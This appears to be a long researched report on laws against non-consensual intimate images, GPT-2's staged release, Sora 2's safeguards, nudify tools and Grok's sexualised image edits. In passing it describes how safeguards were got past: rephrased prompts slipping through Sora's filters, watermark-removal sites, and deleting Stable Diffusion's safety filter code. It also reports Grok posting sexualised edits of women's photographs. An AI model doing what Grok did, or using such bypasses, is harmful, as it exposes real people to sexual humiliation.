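Illinois had a broader law, which did not require intent to harm. Bethany Austin found nude pictures of a neighbour on an iPad she shared with her fiancé. When he told his family that the engagement had ended because of her behaviour, she sent them a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed the pictures. Many people would understand her motive, which made the case hard for the state, but in *People v. Austin* (2019) five of the seven judges upheld the law. They compared it to laws that protect medical records and applied a more lenient test than Vermont's court had, partly because the pictures concerned a purely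 private matter. The two dissenters thought the law restricted speech because of its content and went too far by not requiring malice.

By May 2025 the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws, most under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). None had permanently struck one down, so the prediction that the First Amendment would block this adaptation was wrong, at least in the state courts.

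### Does the motive matter?

Austin's case depended on whether the motive for sharing an image should matter, a question that had divided even the law's supporters. Citron favoured punishing only malicious disclosure, partly so that the law would survive a constitutional challenge. Franks thought the motive should be irrelevant, since the victim is just as exposed whether the man who shared her picture hated her or wanted to amuse his friends.

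A 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supports Franks. About one in twenty respondents admitted sharing someone's sexual image without consent, and 79% of them said they had only been sharing it with friends and had not meant to hurt anyone. Some were surely making excuses, but a prosecutor who has to prove malice beyond reasonable doubt will lose many of these cases.

From April 2015, England and Wales had the narrower version of the law, which made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to cause distress. The maximum sentence was two years. The BBC found that 61% of the 1,160 incidents victims reported to the police between April and December that year led to no action. Figures the charity Refuge later obtained from 24 police forces showed that only 4% of the 13,860 intimate image offences they recorded between January 2019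 and July 2022 had ended in a charge or summons. This was partly because evidence was lacking or victims withdrew, but campaigners also blamed the need to prove intent. Since January 2024, sharing an intimate image without consent has been a crime whatever the motive, and the offence also covers fakes. Parliament could make that change for the whole jurisdiction at once, whereas American campaigners had to persuade fifty state legislatures.

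### How common the abuse is

Estimates depend heavily on who answered the survey and what the researchers counted.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society, 2016 | 3,002 American internet users aged 15 and over | Someone posted a nude or nearly nude image online, or threatened to | 4% |
| Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, 2017 | 3,044 American adults on Facebook | Someone shared a sexually explicit image, or threatened to | about 13% |
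| Australian universities, 2016 | 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49 | Someone took or shared a nude or sexual image, or threatened to share it | more than 20% |
| Australian and British universities, 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and Britain | The same | about 38% |

The two American surveys were only a year apart, so a threefold rise in the abuse probably doesn't explain the difference. The 2016 survey counted only pictures posted online, while the 2017 survey also counted pictures passed around a group of friends. Facebook users who choose to answer questions about this subject may also differ from other people. Excluding threats, the 2016 figure for posting was 2%. Young women were at higher risk, and one in ten women under 30 reported a threat.

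The most widely quoted figures on harm come from 361 victims who answered a questionnaire on the End Revenge Porn website. Of these, 93% reported significant emotional distress and 51% had thought about suicide. People who visit a campaign's website are likely to be among those who suffered most, so the percentages don't describe victims in general. The broader 2017 survey also found that victims had worse psychological health than non-victims, but its figures were less dramatic.

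The surveys cannot show whether the new laws reduced the abuse. The two Australian surveys suggest that it rose between 2016 and 2019, while Australian states were passing their own laws. But people were also taking more intimate pictures during that time. The surveys also asked whether people had ever been victims, and that total can hardly fall soon after a law passes because it includes everyone harmed earlier. The low charge rate in England is a reason to doubt that the first law there deterred many people, although the law gave some victims redress and may have changed what others thought acceptable.

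### The Take It Down Act

Federal law came last. In 2022 Congress let victims sue the person who had disclosed their images, but it did not make the disclosure a federal crime. AI "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, then created new victims, some of whom joined the campaign. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes testimony in Congress by teenagers and their families, including Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate made explicit fakes of her. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, as Legisletter's *S. 146* records, and it became law on 19 May 2025. Cruz credited its success to Berry and three other campaigners in remarks collected in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025).

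The criminal part of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. For an adult's real image, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online
- the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
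- it is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The last item is a compromise in the dispute over motive. Someone who shared a picture for fun can be guilty, but only if sharing it harmed the person in it. For a fake, the prosecutor has to prove lack of consent instead of an expectation of privacy. The Act also adopts the argument about context that Citron and Franks made in 2014, so agreeing to be photographed, or sending someone a picture, does not count as consent to publication.

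The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime, which matters because blackmailers often never publish anything. The Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service warns that a court might decide that sending a picture to one person by email or direct message doesn't count.

The other part of the Act concerns platforms, meaning websites and apps that mainly carry material posted by users, as well as sites that specialise in images shared without consent. When a victim sends a signed request that identifies an image and states that she did not consent to its publication, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade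 Commission (FTC) enforces it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

### The risk of removing too much

The main objection to the Act is that it encourages platforms to delete lawful pictures, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, explains in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, gives the person who posted it no right of appeal, and sets no penalty for a dishonest request. If a moderator thinks a request has a one-in-fifty chance of being genuine, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to about $1,060, while deleting the picture costs the platform almost nothing. The real risk is smaller because the Act punishes only a failure to comply reasonably, but the platform still has an incentive to delete.

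Sex workers who publish their own pictures could lose income this way, and Pfefferkorn also fears for gay and transgender people's posts. Politicians may also be tempted to use the law for themselves. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would do so because nobody was treated worse online, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

Pfefferkorn also thinks the duty could do a lot of good, since many victims live in fear that the pictures will appear whenever somebody searches for their name. Although the Act does not require it, she asks platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many decisions they later reverse, which would show how often people abuse the system.

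An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why victims wanted a legal duty. Researchers from the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted 50 AI-generated nude images from their own accounts, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against nudity without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others. X could be held liable for ignoring a copyright complaint, while its own policy created no such liability. The test was small and covered only one company.

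### Enforcement in 2026

Indicator checked 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to file a report on all but Apple's App Store, although some were hard to find and a few required an account. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. It later warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process.

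James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026, was the first person convicted under the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he sent at least six women threats and nude images of themselves, some real and some made with AI. He also sent the images to one victim's colleagues and made sexual images of local children. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026).

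His sentence makes the Act look tougher than it is, because it covers all of his crimes, including cyberstalking and the material involving children. The charge under the Act carried at most two years. His campaign began in December 2024, so most of it took place before the Act existed. Local police had already arrested him, and a court had ordered him to leave one of the women alone, but the messages started again after three months.

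In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, over AI-made sexual images with millions of views, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). In June, American authorities seized two websites that carried fakes of famous women. Beck thinks the Act has been useful against prolific offenders like these but doubts that it will do as much in cases closer to Jane's, where a former boyfriend or classmate targets one person.

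### Copies that nobody can recall

Even a perfect removal system can remove only the copies it finds. Anyone who saw a picture during the 48 hours may have saved it. Indicator points out that many images circulate in private groups, where victims cannot see them, or on sites that will probably ignore the law.

Since 2021 some large platforms have jointly used a defence called hashing. Software on the victim's device turns the picture into a short code, and the platforms block uploads that produce a matching code, so the victim does not have to show the picture to anyone. This prevents reposting only on the platforms that take part. The Act's duty to find duplicates covers only identical copies, so if someone crops the picture, the victim may have to send a new request.

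People whose pictures had already spread gained the least from the laws they fought for, partly because the US Constitution forbids punishing someone under a criminal law passed after the act. Florida did not pass its law until 2015, three years after Jacobs began her campaign. A woman whose former partner posts her picture today can go to the police, demand its removal within two days and sue him in federal court, largely because women without those options campaigned for them.

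The earlier victims also received almost no compensation. Moore's sentence included a $2,000 fine and an order to pay $145.70 in restitution. The 2025 Act requires courts to order restitution from people convicted of publishing images, but it creates no fund for victims whose abusers are unknown or penniless, and it does not require the companies that profited from the images to compensate victims.

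## GPT-2, the release remembered as a false alarm

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version for nine months because it feared the model would do harm. That harm mostly failed to appear, whereas spam, spoofed calls and leaked photographs all did harm that people could see and respond to. OpenAI has since described its caution as out of proportion to what the model could do, and people who favour early release often cite the episode.

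### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could continue a passage for several paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

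OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the full model and its training data and code. The company wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the risks.

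The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. An open letter in The Gradient, an AI magazine, attributed it to the media coverage. OpenAI made the more modest claim that it did not know what would happen and wanted time to find out.

In May OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" for what it was doing, and it published the remaining versions over the next six months.

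| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large collection of texts written by all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the risks, and a model agreement for sharing AI with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

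### What readers believed

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. The first stage of these surveys had 125 readers for each version of the story, according to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020).

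Kreps and McCain then tested stories that had been cleaned up only by software, with no human editor. They used 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, generated from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model was small enough to be due to chance.

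One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many readers who spotted errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it.

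OpenAI treated the small final gap as a reason to publish the full model. That is sensible for a single release, but a developer who compares each release only with the previous one can reach any level of risk in small steps. In the August post that released a larger model, OpenAI wrote that the 72% result had made it "more cautious about releasing language models".

### Detection and misuse

OpenAI's November detector could recognise the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy. The company thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. To see why, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time will catch 95 of them but also flag 495 posts by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts will be by people. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about one in eleven.

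Forgers could also make detection harder by training the model further on a particular kind of writing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it soon produced propaganda in each style. An existing detector missed most of it, but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. An investigator would therefore have good reason to suspect a network of accounts even if the detector flagged only one or two of every hundred posts.

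Large platforms already had defences that didn't depend on the text. Solaiman and colleagues describe how platforms look for many accounts sharing one internet address, or for suspicious timing and connections between users. These signals can expose a spam campaign whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted this talk, which suggests that the warning attracted some would-be misusers. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence about the most capable attackers, since an intelligence agency would not discuss its plans on a public forum, and OpenAI knew that several governments had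 experimented with the model.

### What the delay cost

The delay hindered researchers most. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction among language researchers in academia as largely negative. One complaint was that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub.

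The four partner institutions could study the full model, but the standard agreement required them to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could report unflattering findings without fear of losing it. The public lost less, because programmers could build on the smaller versions. By July one company had used GPT-2 in a tool that completed lines of code.

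The restriction also depended on other people's cooperation. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some also withheld their models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But later in August two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months.

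Some researchers argued that defenders needed the full model as well. The team behind Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news, had found that Grover was good at detecting its own output, and concluded that publishing such models would help people defend against them. But in OpenAI's tests, a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently did better than one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. To train the RoBERTa detector, researchers needed samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had published in May, six months before the full model. For this defence at least, the premise that release prepares people better than restriction was false. But researchers could not learn from the samples what GPT-2 would write after someone retrained it.

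### The dispute over the lesson

In 2025 OpenAI explained that it no longer expected a sudden leap to AGI, and gave GPT-2 as its example of the caution that came with its earlier view. In April 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "obviously in retrospect" misplaced.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to the 2025 post. He said the GPT-2 release was itself an early form of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that "none of it" rested on expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that OpenAI was now setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence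 of imminent danger.

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. People can worry about spam and fake news without believing in a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment and hoped it would prepare researchers for riskier models, so the release was partly practice. But practice is just as useful if models improve gradually. Brundage's account is slightly oversimplified, because the February announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI revised its position in May, as MIT Technology Review noted that August.

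Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, was more self-critical. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that it is hard to predict when a risk will arrive and how severe it will be, which is "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy now. He also warned that governments rarely give up powers. But he still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

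### What a quiet outcome proves

Seven years after the full release, nobody has traced a major harm to GPT-2. The staged release can hardly explain this, because the only defences it produced were some research and a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone. So OpenAI would probably have done little damage if it had published everything in February 2019.

But if GPT-2 was nearly harmless, its release does not support the adaptation argument, because society had little to adapt to. The same is true of comic books, which people feared would corrupt the young but never did.

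Whether the fear was reasonable depends on what OpenAI knew at the time. If the company had put the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, a few months' delay could easily have been worth it, even though such a delay would look needless afterwards nine times out of ten.

The outcome is also weak evidence about whether one in ten was the right estimate. A quiet outcome had a 90% probability under that estimate and a 99% probability if the risk was one in a hundred, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Ten quiet releases, each independent and equally risky, would favour it by only about 2.6 to 1, whereas a single disaster would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1.

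OpenAI did not publish a probability in 2019, so nobody can score its forecast. To learn from an alarm, a developer would have to state in advance how likely the harm is, when it should appear and how it would come about. If the harm doesn't appear, the developer can work out why. GPT-2 was hard to misuse because its text tended to wander, somebody had to pick out the good samples, and running the model took some skill. Later models removed all three obstacles, so GPT-2's record is weak evidence that those models are safe to release.

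The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that people who wait for visible harm from a rapidly improving technology will respond too late. He defends iterative deployment because it lets developers test a model while they can still turn it off. OpenAI never quite had that option with GPT-2, since it could withhold the next version but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

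### The harms that came later

Several of the misuses OpenAI listed, including AI-written spam and personalised phishing, did appear with stronger models. Propagandists used the technology too. In 2025, researchers at Clemson University reported that a website with ties to Russia had started using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in an experiment they were as persuasive as its earlier ones.

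It is less clear that machine-written propaganda has changed many minds. In June 2025, OpenAI described several covert influence campaigns that had used its models, and its investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR that AI had not generally won them more engagement. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and sees only the campaigns it catches. But the finding is plausible, because a propagandist who can produce as many articles as they like still has to get people to read them.

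OpenAI's 2019 list was therefore broadly right, but the harms came several years later than the company feared. The warning gave people nearly four years to prepare before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but many institutions made little use of that time. Solaiman and colleagues had suggested that educators might need to track information such as how long a text took to write. When students began handing in essays written by ChatGPT, New York City's schools blocked it on their networks. OpenAI released a new detector in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate.

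## AI image and video generators

The harms that OpenAI expected from GPT-2 took years to appear, but image and video generators caused trouble within days of their release. These programs make a picture or video from a written description, or alter a photograph the user supplies. A viewer may believe a fake and act on it. A fake can also humiliate the person it shows, even if every viewer knows a computer made it. Developers who predict that society will adapt are usually thinking of the harm from viewers believing fakes.

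### Altman's defence of Sora 2

OpenAI demonstrated its first video generator, Sora, in February 2024. According to CyberScoop, it delayed the release until after that year's American election because it feared people would use Sora for realistic disinformation. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with sound, more accurate physics and an iPhone app where people scrolled through one another's ten-second videos. The app was invitation-only but had a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

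The next Monday, Altman answered reporters' questions at OpenAI's developer conference (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*). He said that OpenAI would soon no longer be the only company with a good video model, and that other people's videos would have none of its safeguards. He said, "We can use this window to get society to really understand" that the playing field had changed, because AI could now produce video almost indistinguishable from real video. He called this "technological and societal co-evolution" and said he knew of nothing else that worked.

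Altman repeated the idea that month on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He thought it important to "give society a taste of what's coming", since models that could fake anyone would soon be everywhere. He expected this to "mostly be great", with "some adjustment" for society. The Sora team also hoped to establish norms before the technology became more powerful, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*.

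Unlike OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman gave a reason why release should work better than a warning. He said people ignore the company when it talks about a technology and pay attention only when it releases one. The first Sora is a partial counterexample. The film producer Tyler Perry saw OpenAI's demonstrations in February 2024, months before anyone could buy the product, and suspended an $800 million expansion of his studio. But Perry's business depended on what the technology could do. Altman's claim is plausible for ordinary viewers, who may well need to see such videos on their own phones before they take notice. The case for release then depends on whether those viewers learned anything useful.

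The window was also less distinct than he suggested. Google had released a comparable generator, Veo 3, months earlier, and people could already download weaker video models and run them without supervision. (Whether a developer is excused because somebody else would have released the same thing is a separate question.)

### The safeguards

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the protections at launch. Users could not ask for videos of public figures or upload photographs of real people. Anyone who wanted to appear in videos recorded a "cameo" of their face and voice and chose who could use it. Filters checked each request, then the finished frames and soundtrack. Videos downloaded from the app carried a moving watermark and C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin.

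OpenAI tried the filters on thousands of requests that its testers had designed to get past them. The filters blocked 98.4% of the attempts to produce nudity with a real person's likeness and 95.1% of the attempts to produce violence and gore. That means 49 of every thousand attempts at violence and gore got through, and a determined user can keep rephrasing. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* reported that within weeks, accounts on X and TikTok were posting clips of attackers strangling women and girls.

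About a week after Sora 2 launched, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that would erase its watermark. Reporters tried three, and each removed the watermark in seconds. One video without the watermark, of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train, got almost 5 million likes on TikTok, and many viewers thought it was real. Security specialist Rachel Tobac said similar tools could also remove the metadata.

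Some Sora videos may never have had the promised marks. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that all outputs carried a visible watermark and that all Sora videos embedded the metadata. But *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that subscribers who paid $200 a month could download videos without the watermark. Its author also tested the metadata and disputed that all the videos had it.

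A label also helps only if platforms show it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video, with its metadata intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

Partial labelling can even mislead viewers. Suppose one video in five is AI-generated and a third of those are labelled. Of every 300 videos, 60 are AI-generated and 20 of those are labelled, which leaves 40 fakes among the 280 unlabelled videos. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 20% to about 14%, and a viewer who takes it as a sign that the video is real is worse off than before.

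### Who could get the rules changed

OpenAI's ban on depicting public figures did not cover dead people. In Sora's first three weeks, users made and shared videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Others depicted Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Robin Williams, whose daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. It was foreseeable before the release that families might object, and in California a celebrity's heirs own the rights to the celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death.

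OpenAI responded quickly to some of the complaints.

| Date in 2025 | Who objected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Film studios and other copyright holders | Promised them control over the use of their characters, which had been available unless they opted out |
| 5 October | People who had recorded cameos | Let them forbid particular uses, such as political commentary |
| 16 October | King's estate | Blocked videos of King while it improved the safeguards for historical figures |
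| 20 October | The actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies | Announced an agreement with them about the use of actors' likenesses |

A defender of iterative deployment could point to this table. Within three weeks, OpenAI learned things it said it had not foreseen. Altman told reporters that the company had a theory of how people would feel about the videos, but that people responded differently once they saw them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that rights holders were more sensitive about video because it has more emotional force than a still image, a point Rini had made five years earlier.

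Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these uses were predictable. "People are doing exactly what we know what they're going to do," he said in WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* He accused AI companies of releasing products and then trying to "backfill in the safety".

The changes also followed pressure from people with lawyers, unions or famous names. "That's all well and good if you're famous," J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Ortutay and O'Brien for *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (2025). Branch also wrote Public Citizen's letter *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025). It cited a test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, where Sora made convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims. OpenAI kept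 the app open. In October it had called heavy moderation frustrating for users but necessary "while the world is still adjusting to this new technology".

By March 2026 OpenAI was relaxing one of its original restrictions. Its *Creating with Sora safely* said that users could now animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that those people had consented. The next day, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said that other companies would lose access to the model on 24 September.

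Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported, and it earned too little to justify the cost. Harm to the public had little to do with OpenAI's decision to discontinue it. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, complained that things seemed to change only for business reasons. He told Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, that in six months OpenAI had normalised a world in which people were unsure whether they were seeing comedy or footage of a war. Sora may return. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about handing it to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for film-makers.

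### What viewers learned

To find out whether the public learned anything from Sora's release, researchers would have had to test similar people on equally good fakes before and after it. The 2026 experiments show only how people performed once such videos were common.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), researchers asked 87 people to watch 36 video clips, half of them real, and judge whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right 60% of the time, a little better than guessing. They identified 79% of the clips that AI had made by animating a still image, but only 49% of those in which it had extended the edges of a picture and 43% of those it had made from a written description alone. They also labelled 36% of the real clips as AI-generated.

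In *SynthForensics* (2026), 118 participants viewed pairs of videos and could answer that one, both or neither was fake. When a synthetic video appeared beside a real one, they flagged the synthetic one only 40.2% of the time. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2 and two other generators, found that people who overestimated their ability to recognise AI videos were more inclined to share them, though it did not establish that overconfidence caused the sharing.

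A year of exposure evidently did not make people good at spotting fakes. Altman might reply that he never promised it would, and that he wanted people to know such videos existed. Experiments on warnings are a fairer test of that aim. In two online experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes, realistic AI fakes of real people, and then showed them political videos. The warning made people more likely to call any video fake, including the real ones, and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones.

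A fake video can leave many people unsure even when few believe it. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain a fabricated clip of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Of those who saw it without an explanation, only about 15% thought Obama had said it, but more than a third were unsure. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

Knowing that a video is fake does not always cancel its effect. In three experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), people watched a deepfake in which someone confessed to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even if they had read a specific warning beforehand and believed it. Good labels on every deepfake would therefore reduce deception but would not remove all of the videos' influence.

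### The liar's dividend

General suspicion of recordings helps people who have been caught on camera. Citron and another law professor, Bobby Chesney, named this benefit the "liar's dividend": as the public learns about deepfakes, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real recording as one. In September 2025, for example, a video circulated of someone throwing objects out of a White House window. The press office treated it as genuine, but President Trump later said that AI had probably made it. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

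In a 2024 paper, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched a video of it. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read an apology or were shown no response. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the false denial won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It had little effect on those who had watched a video.

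But the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when most people had little reason to doubt a clear recording. If people learned during Altman's window that any video could be fake, the same denial might now succeed against video too. The lesson he wanted to teach protects viewers from false recordings partly by making them trust true ones less. NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) quotes Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former safety manager at TikTok, who worried less about a deepfake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust".

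Asking who published an image would be a more useful habit than judging the image itself, and it is how photographs kept their value as evidence after Photoshop. Some cameras and phones now support this by attaching C2PA records to the pictures they take, so a newspaper can check where a file came from without having to recognise a fake. Like caller ID signing, this works only if every company along the way preserves the record, but it does not need the cooperation of people who make fakes. It will help less for a bystander with an old phone, because her video has no signature and she has no reputation for viewers to rely on.

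### Fakes that nobody needs to believe

Katie Notopoulos, who covers technology for Business Insider, let anyone use her likeness in OpenAI's Sora app as an experiment. Strangers put her face in about a hundred videos, many of them made for fetishes such as pregnancy or overeating. OpenAI's filters blocked nudity, but these videos contained none. She told WBUR that she felt "deeply grossed out". Nobody watching in the app could have mistaken the videos for real, since it contained only AI videos. She had agreed to let people use her likeness, though not for this, and few women in sexual deepfakes have agreed to any use of theirs.

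Six years earlier, an anonymous programmer had begun selling DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. It worked only on women. After Vice's technology site Motherboard wrote about it in June 2019, demand overwhelmed the programmer's servers, and he withdrew the program within about a day. "The world is not yet ready for DeepNude," he wrote. But buyers already had copies, and altered versions soon circulated online. The security company Sensity reported that by July 2020, users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram that appeared to run on DeepNude's code had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. Most users who answered a poll on the bot's channel said they were interested in women they knew.

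Open image models made such tools easier to build. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. Users could disable the safety filter in early versions by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 2023). Stability AI later removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which makes a model worse at producing them, but users could keep the earlier version or retrain the new one. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that let image models depict a particular person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% depicted women. Many were intended for sexual images, and making an add-on took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

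Most users never install a model, because "nudify" websites run one for them. The research company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 sites and estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month and could be earning up to $36 million a year. The two counts cover different sites, so comparing them can't establish whether demand rose or fell. But the trade was still large six years after DeepNude, even though the public had long known that fake nudes existed.

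### Grok on X

X's chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could already reply to posts in public. In late December 2025 X also let any user ask it to edit a picture that somebody else had posted, which made it much easier to sexualise a stranger's photograph. Thousands of people replied to women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results under the original picture, where the woman and her followers could see them.

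The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, or about 190 a minute, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Neither estimate measures the number of victims. The campaign group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear and did not examine the requests, so some of the images may show imaginary people or users who had asked for pictures of themselves.

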